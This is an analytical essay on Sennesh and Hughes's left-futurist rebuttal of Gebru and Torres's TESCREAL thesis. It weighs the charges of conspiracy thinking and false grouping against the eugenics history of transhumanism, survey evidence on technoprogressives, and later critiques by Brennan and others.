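# Sennesh and Hughes's left-futurist case against the TESCREAL critique

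## The thesis under attack: seven movements as one bundle

On 12 June 2023, Eli Sennesh and James J. Hughes published "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" on the blog of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). They were replying to the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who had argued that seven futurist movements with a following in Silicon Valley form a single bundle with roots in eugenics. Sennesh and Hughes called this conspiracy thinking and thought it was a mistake, especially for the left.

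TESCREAL is Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru works on algorithmic bias. She co-founded the group Black in AI and, according to Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru*, founded and directs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres writes on the history and ethics of human extinction and belonged to the longtermist movement for years. Hughes is a sociologist, and the IEET promotes technoprogressivism, the left-wing strand of transhumanism, which supports human enhancement along with equality, democracy and regulation. Sennesh wrote from the same position. Sennesh and Hughes were thus defending their own movement, partly against a former member of a related one.

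### The seven movements

Torres went through the movements letter by letter in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a long magazine article in Truthdig. Most of the dates come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular companion to Gebru and Torres's later paper.

- Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. The biologist Julian Huxley gave it its name in 1957, and an organised movement formed in the late 1980s.
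- Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, with a libertarian faith in free markets and boundless expansion. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its Extropy Institute in 1988; the institute closed in 2006.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that self-improving AI will set off an "intelligence explosion", after which change outruns human understanding. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects this moment, the Singularity, in 2045.
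- Cosmism has nineteenth-century Russian forerunners, but Gebru and Torres mean the modern version in the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's manifesto of 2010: humans merge with machines, upload their minds and spread through the universe, re-engineering it as they go.
- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to improve human reasoning.
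- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its Oxford centre dates from 2011, and its first concern was global poverty.
- Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. It grew out of effective altruism, and the word dates from 2017.

In the Truthdig article, Torres describes transhumanism in harsher terms than those above, as a project to re-engineer the species into "a superior new race of 'posthumans'".

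### Four reasons for a single bundle

In a March 2023 social media thread, Torres gave four reasons for treating the seven movements as one: they descend from Anglo-American eugenics, their communities overlap, their worldviews interlock, and they influence the people who build AI. The critics' longer texts elaborate on each reason.

The eugenics lineage starts with Francis Galton, who wanted to improve the human stock. He published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869 and coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Positive eugenics encouraged more births among people its advocates judged fit, and negative eugenics kept those they judged unfit from passing on their traits. California carried out forced sterilisations from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the Californian programme as a template. Julian Huxley links eugenics to transhumanism. He named transhumanism in 1957, writing that humanity could transcend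 itself if it controlled the mechanisms of heredity, and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

At a live event with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained how eugenics led to transhumanism. Some early eugenicists asked why they should stop at perfecting humanity and not try to create a superior species. This was the transhumanist goal, but for decades there was no way to pursue it, because first-wave eugenics could only influence who had children with whom, over many generations. Genetic engineering and other new technologies then made changes within a single generation seem possible. Gebru and Torres call the result second-wave eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, dates it to the 1990s.

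The newer kind is usually called liberal eugenics, meaning genetic selection or enhancement chosen by parents or individuals rather than imposed by the state. Its defenders use "liberal" to distinguish it from the coercive eugenics of the past. Torres considers it uncontroversial that transhumanism is a form of liberal eugenics, and thinks a liberal programme would in practice end up restricting freedom.

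Torres extends transhumanism's ancestry to the other six movements by treating transhumanism as the "backbone" of the bundle. On this account, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variants of transhumanism, and transhumanists also started the rationalist community. Effective altruism is roughly what happened when rationalists turned to ethics, and longtermism came out of effective altruism.

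Gebru and Torres also hold that the prejudices of the first wave were passed down with its ideas. Their most notorious example is an email that Nick Bostrom, later the founder of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, asserting that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for the racial slur in it but, according to Torres, did not retract the claim about race and intelligence. They also cite Bostrom's inclusion of a future in which less intellectually gifted people outbreed the rest in a list of possible existential risks (catastrophes that would destroy humanity's long-term potential). Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that would have taken points from anyone with an IQ below 120. Torres admitted at the live event to having missed much of this while still a member.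 Gebru had expected a subtle connection to eugenics and was surprised to find that "the link is direct".

Bostrom is again the main example of how the communities overlap. He is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, anticipates the Singularity, has worked closely with Goertzel, ran an institute that for years shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and helped found longtermism. Listing such connections person by person made the paper's draft unmanageable, and the acronym began as a way to shorten it. Torres compares the movements to suburban sprawl, in which towns have grown into each other until no clear border remains.

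The Truthdig article defines "TESCREAList" in two ways. Early on, it means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later, it means anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies", a much broader definition, and the examples there include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the philosopher William MacAskill, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

The third reason is the shared worldview, in which technology brings abundance, an end to ageing, and a posthuman civilisation of trillions spread among the stars. The most direct route to this future is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general abilities at or above the human level. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky want AGI stopped, while "accelerationists" such as the investor Marc Andreessen want it built fast. In Torres's view, both want the same utopia but disagree about how likely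 AGI is to kill everyone first.

Longtermism adds a calculation to this picture. Torres cites one by Bostrom, which assumes a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives, or 10^50 expected lives. Reducing the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, would then save 10^30 expected lives. (Bostrom puts the gain at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10^20, but the conclusion is the same.) Any present-day good looks small beside such a number, and Torres fears that people who accept the calculation could justify almost anything to protect that future.

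The thread's last reason was influence, which the critics trace mainly through funding. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and aimed to build a "transhuman" version. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, secured early backing from the investor Peter Thiel after a Singularity Summit in 2010, and from Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on existential risk. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged US$1 billion to OpenAI at its founding in 2015. Former OpenAI staff set up Anthropic in 2021, and according to Globaia's account of the paper, US$500 million of its first US$704 million came from Bankman-Fried's companies. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit, but considers that only part of the explanation. Gebru's reason for writing was the change in scale. A decade earlier these ideas had been fringe in her field and she could avoid the people who held them,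 but now they were behind its largest companies.

### The paper of April 2024

The full argument appeared on 14 April 2024 as "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". It was part of *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited for the online journal First Monday. According to a participant in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue gathered papers on power in AI that had not found a venue elsewhere, and the contributors reviewed one another's work.

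The paper opens by describing how engineers test for safety. They specify a system's task and conditions of use, then check whether it performs safely within them. AGI has no such specific task, and its builders do not even agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while the standard AI textbook describes a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. Gebru and Torres argue that if a machine is supposed to do anything under any circumstances, nobody can design tests for what it should and should not do, so nobody can establish that it is safe.

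Gebru and Torres use the TESCREAL ideologies to explain why so many people in the field treat building AGI as an obvious goal. Jaiswal lists the evidence they use to identify these ideologies: the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on projects and their funders, and the scholarly literature on eugenics and transhumanism. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the framework behind much of the AGI goal "is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Gebru and Torres argue that, because of this origin, racism, ableism, sexism and class prejudice remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and the systems it produces harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

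The paper lists four properties that the movements in the bundle share, and these only partly match the four reasons given in the March thread. Eugenic descent and overlapping membership are now combined into one property. The shared worldview has become a shared eschatology, a doctrine of the end times that includes both a paradise and an apocalypse. Discriminatory attitudes are now a separate property, and influence is still on the list.

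Gebru and Torres then turn to the harm that the pursuit of AGI has already done. One example is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. General systems also need enormous models and datasets, which do considerable environmental damage, and little is known about what the data contain. The organisation behind LAION-5B, a set of five billion images for training image generators, took it down in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it. A start-up that translates Ethiopian languages lost investors who believed that OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big models do poorly in those languages. The paper also discusses Kenyan workers who earned as little as US$1.32 an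 hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. Gebru and Torres say that talk of machines that think draws attention away from the companies responsible, and they make a similar complaint about talk of existential risk.

Their proposal is more modest than their diagnosis. They want researchers to stop trying to build an everything-machine and instead build "well-defined, well-scoped systems that prioritize people's safety", such as a translation tool for particular languages. Someone can test a system like that against its stated purpose. A reader could accept this advice on engineering grounds alone, without having any view about Galton or Huxley.

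Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who aims to build AGI subscribes to these worldviews, and that some who work on it may not realise how close they are to them. Their claim is about what drives the race to build AGI, so it chiefly concerns those who set its goals and fund it. Globaia applies the same caution to the movements, noting that people associated with them do not all believe everything in the bundle. Torres had said something similar in the Truthdig article, adding that the most influential figures often champion the most radical views. At the Truthdig event, Gebru went further, saying that the "REAL" half of the acronym, from rationalism to longtermism, need not be transhumanist. She saw the urge to maximise some quantity of value in all seven movements. Torres agreed that utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should produce the greatest total well-being, was influential,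 but noted that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian.

### What the essay could answer

Most of these texts had not been published when Sennesh and Hughes wrote. Torres had opened Truthdig's series *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* on 23 January 2023 with an article on Bostrom, longtermism and eugenics. The thread with the four reasons followed in March. In May the Washington Spectator ran an explainer by Dave Troy that tied TESCREAL to a rightward turn in Silicon Valley, and the Financial Times carried a short description of the bundle. On 5 June the blogger Ben Werdmuller shared coverage of the two critics under the headline *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists*. The IEET essay came out on 12 June. Torres's long article on the acronym, dated 15 June, describes the paper with Gebru as "as-yet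 unpublished". That paper came out ten months later.

Sennesh and Hughes were therefore answering threads, talks and early press coverage, some of it by writers other than Gebru and Torres. It would be unfair to fault them for not addressing the argument about testing as the 2024 paper develops it, or that paper's allowance for people who do not share the worldview. Their complaints about the critique's tone and sweep have to be checked first against what was public that spring. Whether those complaints also apply to the 2024 paper is a separate question, because by then Gebru and Torres had written out at length what the March 2023 thread only listed.

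## The charge of conspiracy thinking

Sennesh and Hughes presented Gebru and Torres's bundle thesis as a theory about a "cabal of Silicon Valley elites" promoting a toxic and reactionary set of ideas. On their reading, Gebru and Torres think that these elites, along with a worldwide network of companies, universities and nonprofits, are invested in the bundle. Sennesh and Hughes called this a "conspiracy framework", within which the two critics try to connect the dots between futurist ideas and eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. They also laid down a general rule, that conspiracy analysis is "always a misleading way to understand the world". (The account of the essay given here rests on passages quoted in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on published accounts of the essay, and on the authors' other writings and interviews.)

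The essay quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who had mocked the label that year by describing futurists who meet in secret bars to plot the creation of an absurd number of digital minds. The secrecy that a conspiracy needs comes from this joke, and the word "cabal" comes from Sennesh and Hughes. The four reasons Torres gave in March 2023 could all hold without anyone having agreed on a plan.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar point and thought the accusation was in bad faith. The commenter considered including cosmism a stretch, but wrote that the other movements were obviously linked and that their labels all applied to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In the commenter's view, putting people in a loose, unflattering category might be unfair, but every political movement does it, and it is not conspiracy theorising. The only evidence of conspiracy thinking the commenter found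 in the essay was that the critics associated TESCREAL with eugenics, and the commenter thought that association had some basis because liberal eugenics has plenty of support in these communities.

For example, the commenter said that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had a whole chapter on raising human intelligence by selective breeding. Other users corrected this. The chapter covers five possible routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole-brain emulation in software, biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Selective breeding gets one paragraph in the section on biology, where Bostrom sets it aside as slow and likely to meet "major political and moral hurdles". The commenter then changed "selective breeding" to "genetic selection" but still said the book had a whole chapter on it. Another user replied that no such chapter existed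 and that Bostrom was discussing how superintelligence might come about, not recommending that anyone produce it by genetic selection.

The correction removes one piece of evidence for the link with eugenics but does not affect the commenter's main point, that an unflattering category is not a conspiracy theory. It also shows how a person can make a false connection without believing in a plot, since the commenter half remembered a book and mistook its survey of possibilities for advocacy.

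### What makes something a conspiracy theory

Benjamin Dow's definition of a conspiracy theory can settle some of this dispute. In *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip...* (2026), an article in The Skeptic, Dow, a management professor who studies belief in conspiracy theories, defines one as an explanation that attributes an event or set of circumstances to a secret plot by powerful actors with malevolent ends. Such a theory may be true, since organisations do sometimes coordinate in secret and mislead the public. It becomes dangerous when people will consider no other explanation, and especially when they dismiss contrary evidence or treat it as further proof of the plot. Dow thinks it reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding information, but he distinguishes this suspicion from the belief that they are building AI to destroy jobs so that everyone comes to depend on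 a universal basic income.

If Dow is right that some conspiracy theories are true, Sennesh and Hughes's general rule is too strong. Showing that the bundle thesis is a conspiracy theory would justify asking for better evidence, but it would not refute the thesis. Dow also points out that people can allege conspiracy to avoid an argument. Donald Trump called efforts to restrict AI and data centres a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China, and offered no evidence of a plot. Sennesh and Hughes did more than that by also arguing about the history and politics of the movements, but they still needed to show that the word "conspiracy" fitted, because it is damaging.

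### An ideology in print

*Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* (Torres, July 2026) answered the essay by name. It called the accusation "risible" on the grounds that the bundle thesis is a descriptive claim about which ideologies produced Silicon Valley's worldview. Torres added that Sennesh and Hughes relied on a handful of social media posts and wrote before Torres or Gebru had published anything on TESCREAL or given a talk or podcast interview about it. Gebru does not seem to have replied to the essay.

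The press had covered TESCREAL in May, so social media posts were not the only material available. Still, the material was thin, which may explain part of the misunderstanding. A list of connections between named people looks more like a conspiracy theory when it appears without its sources and argument.

The claim that AI's leaders share an ideology plainly does not meet Dow's requirement of secrecy. Torres tells doubters to read the founding documents, which were written to attract readers. They include Max More's "The Extropian Principles" (1998), Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" (1999), several of Bostrom's papers from 2002 onwards, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). Musk has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", and for a time in 2023 Andreessen described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.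 One user, replying to the forum post about the essay, agreed that TESCREAL was real and added that it was mostly good.

The people concerned are powerful, but whether their ends are malevolent depends on who is judging. Torres says the critics introduced the term for people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous. A commenter on LessWrong, where Torres cross-posted the July article, complained that it cites many sources for the movements' hopes and none for these accusations. The critics' earlier texts do cite some, such as Bostrom's 1996 email. But Torres does not say that talk of utopia hides another purpose. Torres is most alarmed by the aim of replacing humanity with posthumans, and the evidence for it comes from public statements. Yudkowsky, for instance, said on a podcast that he would accept the sacrifice of all humanity if it were the only reliable way to get superintelligences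 that cared about each other and enjoyed their existence. Most people would call that a terrible outcome, but Yudkowsky was openly describing a trade he thought worth making.

In the Truthdig article, Torres allows for the profit motive as well as ideology. The July article makes the strong claim that a complete explanation of the race to build superintelligence has to mention all seven ideologies. This makes each ideology a necessary part of the explanation, but leaves room for money, rivalry between companies and much else.

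Torres's handling of contrary evidence is more open to Dow's objection. In the July article, Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many do not use the word because the belief is too ordinary to mention, just as Torres has never announced a belief that the Earth is round. On this view, a person's silence about transhumanism is no evidence against the claim. One LessWrong reader thought the claim must be far off, guessing that 5 to 10 per cent of adults in Silicon Valley and fewer than 20 per cent of employees at technology companies were transhumanists in Torres's sense. Torres gives no survey to support the claim.

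Torres treats quarrels inside the bundle similarly, attributing them to the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of people with a lot in common to fight over minor differences, and warning readers not to be fooled by TESCREALists who insist that their communities are very different. This may be true of particular quarrels, but as a general method it is risky, and it is the kind of reasoning Dow warns about. If both agreement and bitter disagreement show that people share a worldview, it is hard to see what would count against the claim.

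Torres does leave some ways to prove the thesis wrong, however. In the July article, a person must believe that we ought to create a posthuman species to count as a TESCREAList, and Torres accepts that some effective altruists do not believe this, so a particular person can turn out not to belong. Torres groups doomers with accelerationists on the basis of public statements by Yudkowsky and the accelerationist Gil Verdon, which readers can check. Torres also challenges the acronym's critics, naming Seth Lazar, to explain the race to superintelligence without mentioning all seven ideologies. A successful explanation would refute a central claim.

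### The Coxon resignation

A remark Torres made in September 2026 comes closer to Dow's definition. Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic after three years as a researcher there, warning of AI's dangers. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, 100 million people saw his posts. On 23 September, Torres wrote in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) that AI safety, the research field concerned mainly with loss of control and catastrophe from advanced AI, had gone mainstream. Torres credited "what appears to be a coordinated effort" among "TESCREAL folks" to publicise the resignation.

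Torres hedged the remark with "appears" and linked it to a Wall Street Journal article about Coxon. The next day, the technology publication Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, reported in a social media post that DEY., a public relations firm representing many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any third party. One source said that DEY. had also arranged interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another well-known figure in AI safety, to overlap with Coxon's going public. On 25 September the conservative site RedState repeated the story as fact under Smith's headline *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), but this repetition does not confirm the original report.

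If Pirate Wires was right, people secretly coordinated and Coxon denied it, so Torres was at least partly correct, and disbelieving the denial was not conspiracy thinking. But public relations firms routinely book interviews for clients, and AI companies have publicists too. Using an undisclosed publicist is open to criticism, but it is far from a malevolent plot.

The malevolent end appears in the rest of Torres's article, where Torres argues that the aims of AI safety, as its founders conceived them, are broadly "pro-extinctionist". Torres starts from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which on Torres's reading defined an existential risk as anything that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans. The field's central task, alignment, is to ensure that superintelligence does not cause an existential catastrophe. On these definitions, an aligned superintelligence would therefore bring about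 the posthuman utopia. A reader who combines this argument with the opening remark could conclude that a coordinated group is popularising a project to replace humanity.

That conclusion would go too far. Someone can fear that AI will kill everyone without accepting Bostrom's definition of an existential risk or wanting anything posthuman, and Torres offers no evidence there about what Coxon or the people who promoted him want. Torres does limit the claim to the field as traditionally conceived, and draws on published work to describe the field's aims.

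The label "TESCREAL folks" makes Torres's remark more sweeping than it needed to be. On 15 September Torres had posted that "TESCREAL" is simply a name for the Silicon Valley worldview and that a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts it. Under that definition, the label covers many of the people who run Anthropic as well as the people helping a former employee to attack it. Pirate Wires had accused one firm and some of its clients, who could answer the accusation. Torres extended the accusation of coordination to a whole milieu, so Sennesh and Hughes's complaint about connecting dots has some force here. The remark cannot justify what they wrote in 2023, though, because it came three years later.

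By November Torres was giving a more ordinary explanation of the press coverage. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) complains that journalists keep giving a platform to Bostrom, Coxon, Soares and others, and blames ignorance, saying that many reporters seem to know little about the TESCREAL worldview or where it came from. The article is meant to teach them, which would have little point if Torres believed the press was part of a plot.

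Wallens (2026) takes the acronym further in *Red Lines*, an article for the Reactionary Politics Research Network that uses TESCREAL to examine warnings about AI from company chiefs and former employees. According to its subtitle, these claims of an apocalypse "Conceal Their True Reactionary Aims". This accuses powerful people of having hidden and harmful purposes, which meets most of Dow's definition. It meets the rest only if the people giving the warnings planned the deception together. Torres explains the same warnings differently. In Torres's account, the early TESCREALists came to fear superintelligence because they expected so much from it, and Torres reports having once held those beliefs.

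## The charge of false grouping and the ignored left wing

Sennesh and Hughes thought the grouping was wrong, whether or not anyone had alleged a plot. They argued that the seven philosophies cannot form a single creed because their tenets exclude one another. In a linked argument, they said that each philosophy has a progressive wing and that Gebru and Torres leave these wings out when they describe the bundle as reactionary.

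How well these arguments work depends on what "bundle" means. Gebru and Torres use the word for shared ancestry, overlapping membership and shared doctrine, each of which requires different evidence.

Shared ancestry means that the movements grew out of one another or out of a common source. The evidence for it is the history of who founded what, who read whom, and who hired whom. Movements with the same ancestor can still have opposite goals.

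To show that the same people belong to several of the movements, a researcher would have to survey a sample of effective altruists, for example, to find what share are also transhumanists, and compare that with the share among similar people outside the movement. A list of famous people with several affiliations shows only that the movements overlap among their prominent members.

Shared doctrine means people in the different movements believe the same things. Founding texts are good evidence of what the founders believed, but finding out what their followers believe requires asking them. The shared beliefs also have to be distinctive, since plenty of people who have never heard of transhumanism would like to cure ageing-related disease.

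### Do the tenets conflict?

The strong form of the incompatibility argument fails. A person can, without contradiction, think that people should be free to enhance themselves, expect an intelligence explosion and give great weight to the far future, as Bostrom does. Effective altruism and rationalism are even easier to combine with the rest, since one is a way of choosing good works and the other is an attempt to reason better.

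Conflicts over strategy are easier to find. In IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes wrote that all three outlooks start from the belief that rapid and radical technological change is coming this century, but that technoprogressives reject "religious, millennialist beliefs" about it and insist that making the future safe, fair and democratic takes political struggle. Someone who expects a superintelligence to abolish scarcity has less reason to join that struggle. Yet in one IEET survey of its own audience, 58% of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else. Hughes suggested that the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order has long appealed to the revolutionary left.

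The sharpest contradictions are within transhumanism. In the journal Zygon, Hughes distinguished five strands: extropian libertarians, the liberal democrats of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), singularitarians, religious transhumanists and technoprogressives. Thomas (2025), in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, calls transhumanism "a distinctly schismatic discourse", with more agreement about its broad definition than about the futures it inspires. A person's transhumanism is therefore a poor guide to their politics, which matters for Sennesh and Hughes's argument about the ignored left wing. These divisions don't show that transhumanism excludes longtermism or effective altruism.

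### Technoprogressives and extropians

The WTA began in the late 1990s, partly as a European reaction to the extropians' faith in free markets. Hughes, who later ran it, harshly criticized the older current, and made some of Gebru and Torres's complaints two decades before the argument over TESCREAL. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), he described much transhumanist politics as the product of "elitist, male, American libertarianism". He argued that libertarian transhumanists cared only about individual liberty, so they had little to offer people who worried about the fairness and safety of new technology, and little interest in solidarity between "posthumans" and "normals". He also listed a "neo-Nazi transhumanism" among the movement's political currents.

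Hughes set out his alternative in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), which defines transhumanism as the idea that people can use reason to overcome the limits of the human condition. That definition favours neither markets nor the state. The political questions are who gets the enhancements and who regulates them. Hughes wanted equal access, so that enhancement would not widen the gap between classes. Ronald Bailey, a libertarian transhumanist, reviewed the book in Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway* and found it "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded". But he shared its interest in a new political order, in which the main divide would run between transhumanists and opponents of biotechnology and cut across left and right, so for some purposes the two wings saw themselves as one camp.

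They also fought. In *Politics of the WTA*, a 2006 message to the extropians' mailing list, Hughes described his years in the Democratic Socialists of America and dismissed the claim that the WTA was itself a socialist organisation as "simply incomprehensible".

The *Technoprogressive Declaration*, published by Hughes (2014), is the clearest short statement of the left-wing position. Activists from Britain, France and the United States agreed on the text at a transhumanist conference in Paris in November 2014. Their core commitment was that human emancipation requires both technological progress and democracy. They wanted governments to spend far more on anti-ageing research and to give everybody access to the resulting therapies. They also wanted a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education for all, and international cooperation against existential risks. They named as allies organisations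 of workers and the unemployed, and the movements for disability rights, reproductive rights and the rights of sexual and gender minorities.

An early extropian could have agreed with much of this about longer lives and control over one's own body, but would have disagreed about the state. The IEET (2016) recalled that it had started by gathering transhumanists "who broadly agreed that there should be governments", and that these should be democratic and provide public goods.

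Sennesh and Hughes use "left futurism" as a broader term for a left politics with its own positive vision of the technological future. Their 2025 interview on the podcast Bungacast covered the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what an alternative might be. Hughes has elsewhere counted Afrofuturism, feminist science fiction, the free software movement and campaigns for a guaranteed income among the left-futurist currents, and many people in them would not call themselves transhumanists.

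Transhumanism has a progressive wing, but the claim that all seven movements have one is harder to support. Effective altruism began with global poverty, and the IEET found left-wing supporters of singularitarianism among its readers. But libertarianism partly defined extropianism, and transhumanists who rejected it organised elsewhere.

### Does descent from eugenicists matter?

Technoprogressives and extropians share an ancestor in Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name. If his presidency of the Eugenics Society discredits either wing, it discredits both.

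An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true or whether its aims are good, and philosophers call the assumption that it does the genetic fallacy. Its origin can still be a reason to examine it more closely. A present view may depend on a premise inherited from the eugenicists, such as the belief that a person's worth varies with intelligence, or a community may have passed on the old prejudices along with the old ideas. Gebru and Torres claim that the prejudices were passed on, but the evidence for this has to come from the present or the recent past. Bostrom's email and the scoring system that Cremer described are such evidence, but they concern one man and one internal document and cannot show what members of seven movements think.

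The left wing is also open to the charge of eugenics. The Paris declaration supports "genomic choice" alongside contraception and abortion, and denies any distinction between therapy and enhancement. Genetic selection by parents is liberal eugenics on the usual definition, whatever the parents' politics. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids".

Technoprogressives can answer that the worst wrongs of the old eugenics were coercion and contempt for poor and disabled people. They can add that free choice, universal access and an alliance with the disability rights movement are meant to prevent both. Torres doubts that the choice would stay free. The two sides disagree about what would happen under a particular policy, and their disagreement doesn't depend on anything Huxley wrote.

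### Members and money

Hughes ran surveys of members' politics as secretary general of the WTA, which had about 2,000 members. In *Left Transhumanism*, a conversation with another left-wing transhumanist, he recalled that only about 20% were libertarians. About 40% were on the left in some sense, from social democrats to Marxist-Leninists, and 1 or 2% were on the far right. These are round figures from memory, and Hughes has a stake in them, but they suggest the movement was far from uniformly libertarian.

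Respondents to the IEET's own surveys lean further left. After one survey, the IEET described its constituency as mostly secular, left-leaning transhumanists, though it also included religious people, non-transhumanists and people outside the left. Of the technoprogressives, 32% belonged to Humanity+ (formerly the WTA), and the institute acknowledged that its base was mostly male and white or European. According to the IEET's *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?*, almost half of technoprogressives called themselves democratic socialists or chose another radical-left label. The IEET exists to promote left-wing transhumanism and will naturally find left-wing transhumanists among its readers, so neither survey can show how common they are in the movement.

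The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011), a smaller group with 120 members at the end of 2010, had a different political mix. In its member survey, 51% were progressive on cultural questions, but only 21% were progressive on economic ones and 35% were conservative, so a single left–right label would misdescribe many of them.

None of these surveys sampled effective altruists or LessWrong readers, so they cannot show how those communities vote or how many of their members are transhumanists. The surveys are also old, and Hughes said in the same conversation that things had changed significantly, partly because billionaire money had entered the movement. He had worried about this for years. The aims stated in the abstract of a talk, IEET's *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014), include countering the "hegemony of billionaires, neoreactionaries, and corporations" within transhumanism.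 (Neoreactionaries want to replace democracy with some form of authoritarian rule.) Hughes has also said that the left lost its seats on the association's board around 2009, and that libertarians and singularitarians came to dominate the movement with Peter Thiel's help.

This is the most awkward evidence for the essay's argument that critics ignore transhumanism's left wing, and it comes from one of the essay's co-authors. Gebru and Torres focus mainly on the people who direct and fund the race to AGI. If billionaires already dominated transhumanism in 2014, its socialist members do little to change that picture. They matter much more if the critics mean that transhumanism itself is reactionary, as their talk of a eugenic movement often suggests.

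### Brennan, Habryka and Lazar

The best-known objection from inside the bundle is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a 2024 article in the magazine Asterisk by the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan. Brennan nevertheless concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions despite their quarrel: that human minds are not special, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares this to American politics. A medieval peasant would be struck less by the differences between Republicans and Democrats than by their agreement on voting, free criticism and equal laws, and would need the term "liberal democracy" to make sense of both parties.

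Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Rationalists and effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to its strange conclusion, and they do this at different points. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Others accept the case for worrying about AI but not the view that a larger, worse-off population can be better than a smaller, happier one. Brennan also denies that people in AI safety rely on calculations like Bostrom's, in which a tiny probability outweighs everything else. They mostly expect dangerous AI well before 2100, and the philosophers among them often treat such calculations as paradoxes to be solved.

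The comparison with liberal democracy is apt and shows the limits of a label like TESCREAL. Both American parties can fairly be called liberal democratic, but that does not make either responsible for the other's tax policy. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen may share a picture of the future without either being responsible for Bostrom's email.

Brennan was still objecting two years later. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many AI safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. But Brennan also says many rationalists and effective altruists end up disliking Andreessen because the two sides have "very similar views in a lot of ways", just as Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. Torres explains these quarrels in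 a very similar way.

Brennan and Torres disagree more about extinction. Brennan calls Yudkowsky one of the most "profoundly anti-death" people imaginable and cannot see how such a person could be pro-extinction. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a digital copy with someone's memories and personality is still that person. If it is, people could survive as uploaded minds, but the human species, which is Torres's focus, could still be extinct.

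Oliver Habryka, who revived LessWrong in 2017, made fun of the acronym on the podcast episode *The Deep Lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka TBC Episode*. He joked that after ten years in the field he had "never in my life met a Cosmist", though he was apparently plotting with them. The joke is often repeated without his next point, which was that the acronym was an attempt to solve a real problem, because there is a large connected ecosystem with no good name. His own term for it lists rationalism, effective altruism, AI safety and existential risk, which he admitted was a mouthful. He objected that critics had coined "TESCREAL" to attack the people it describes.

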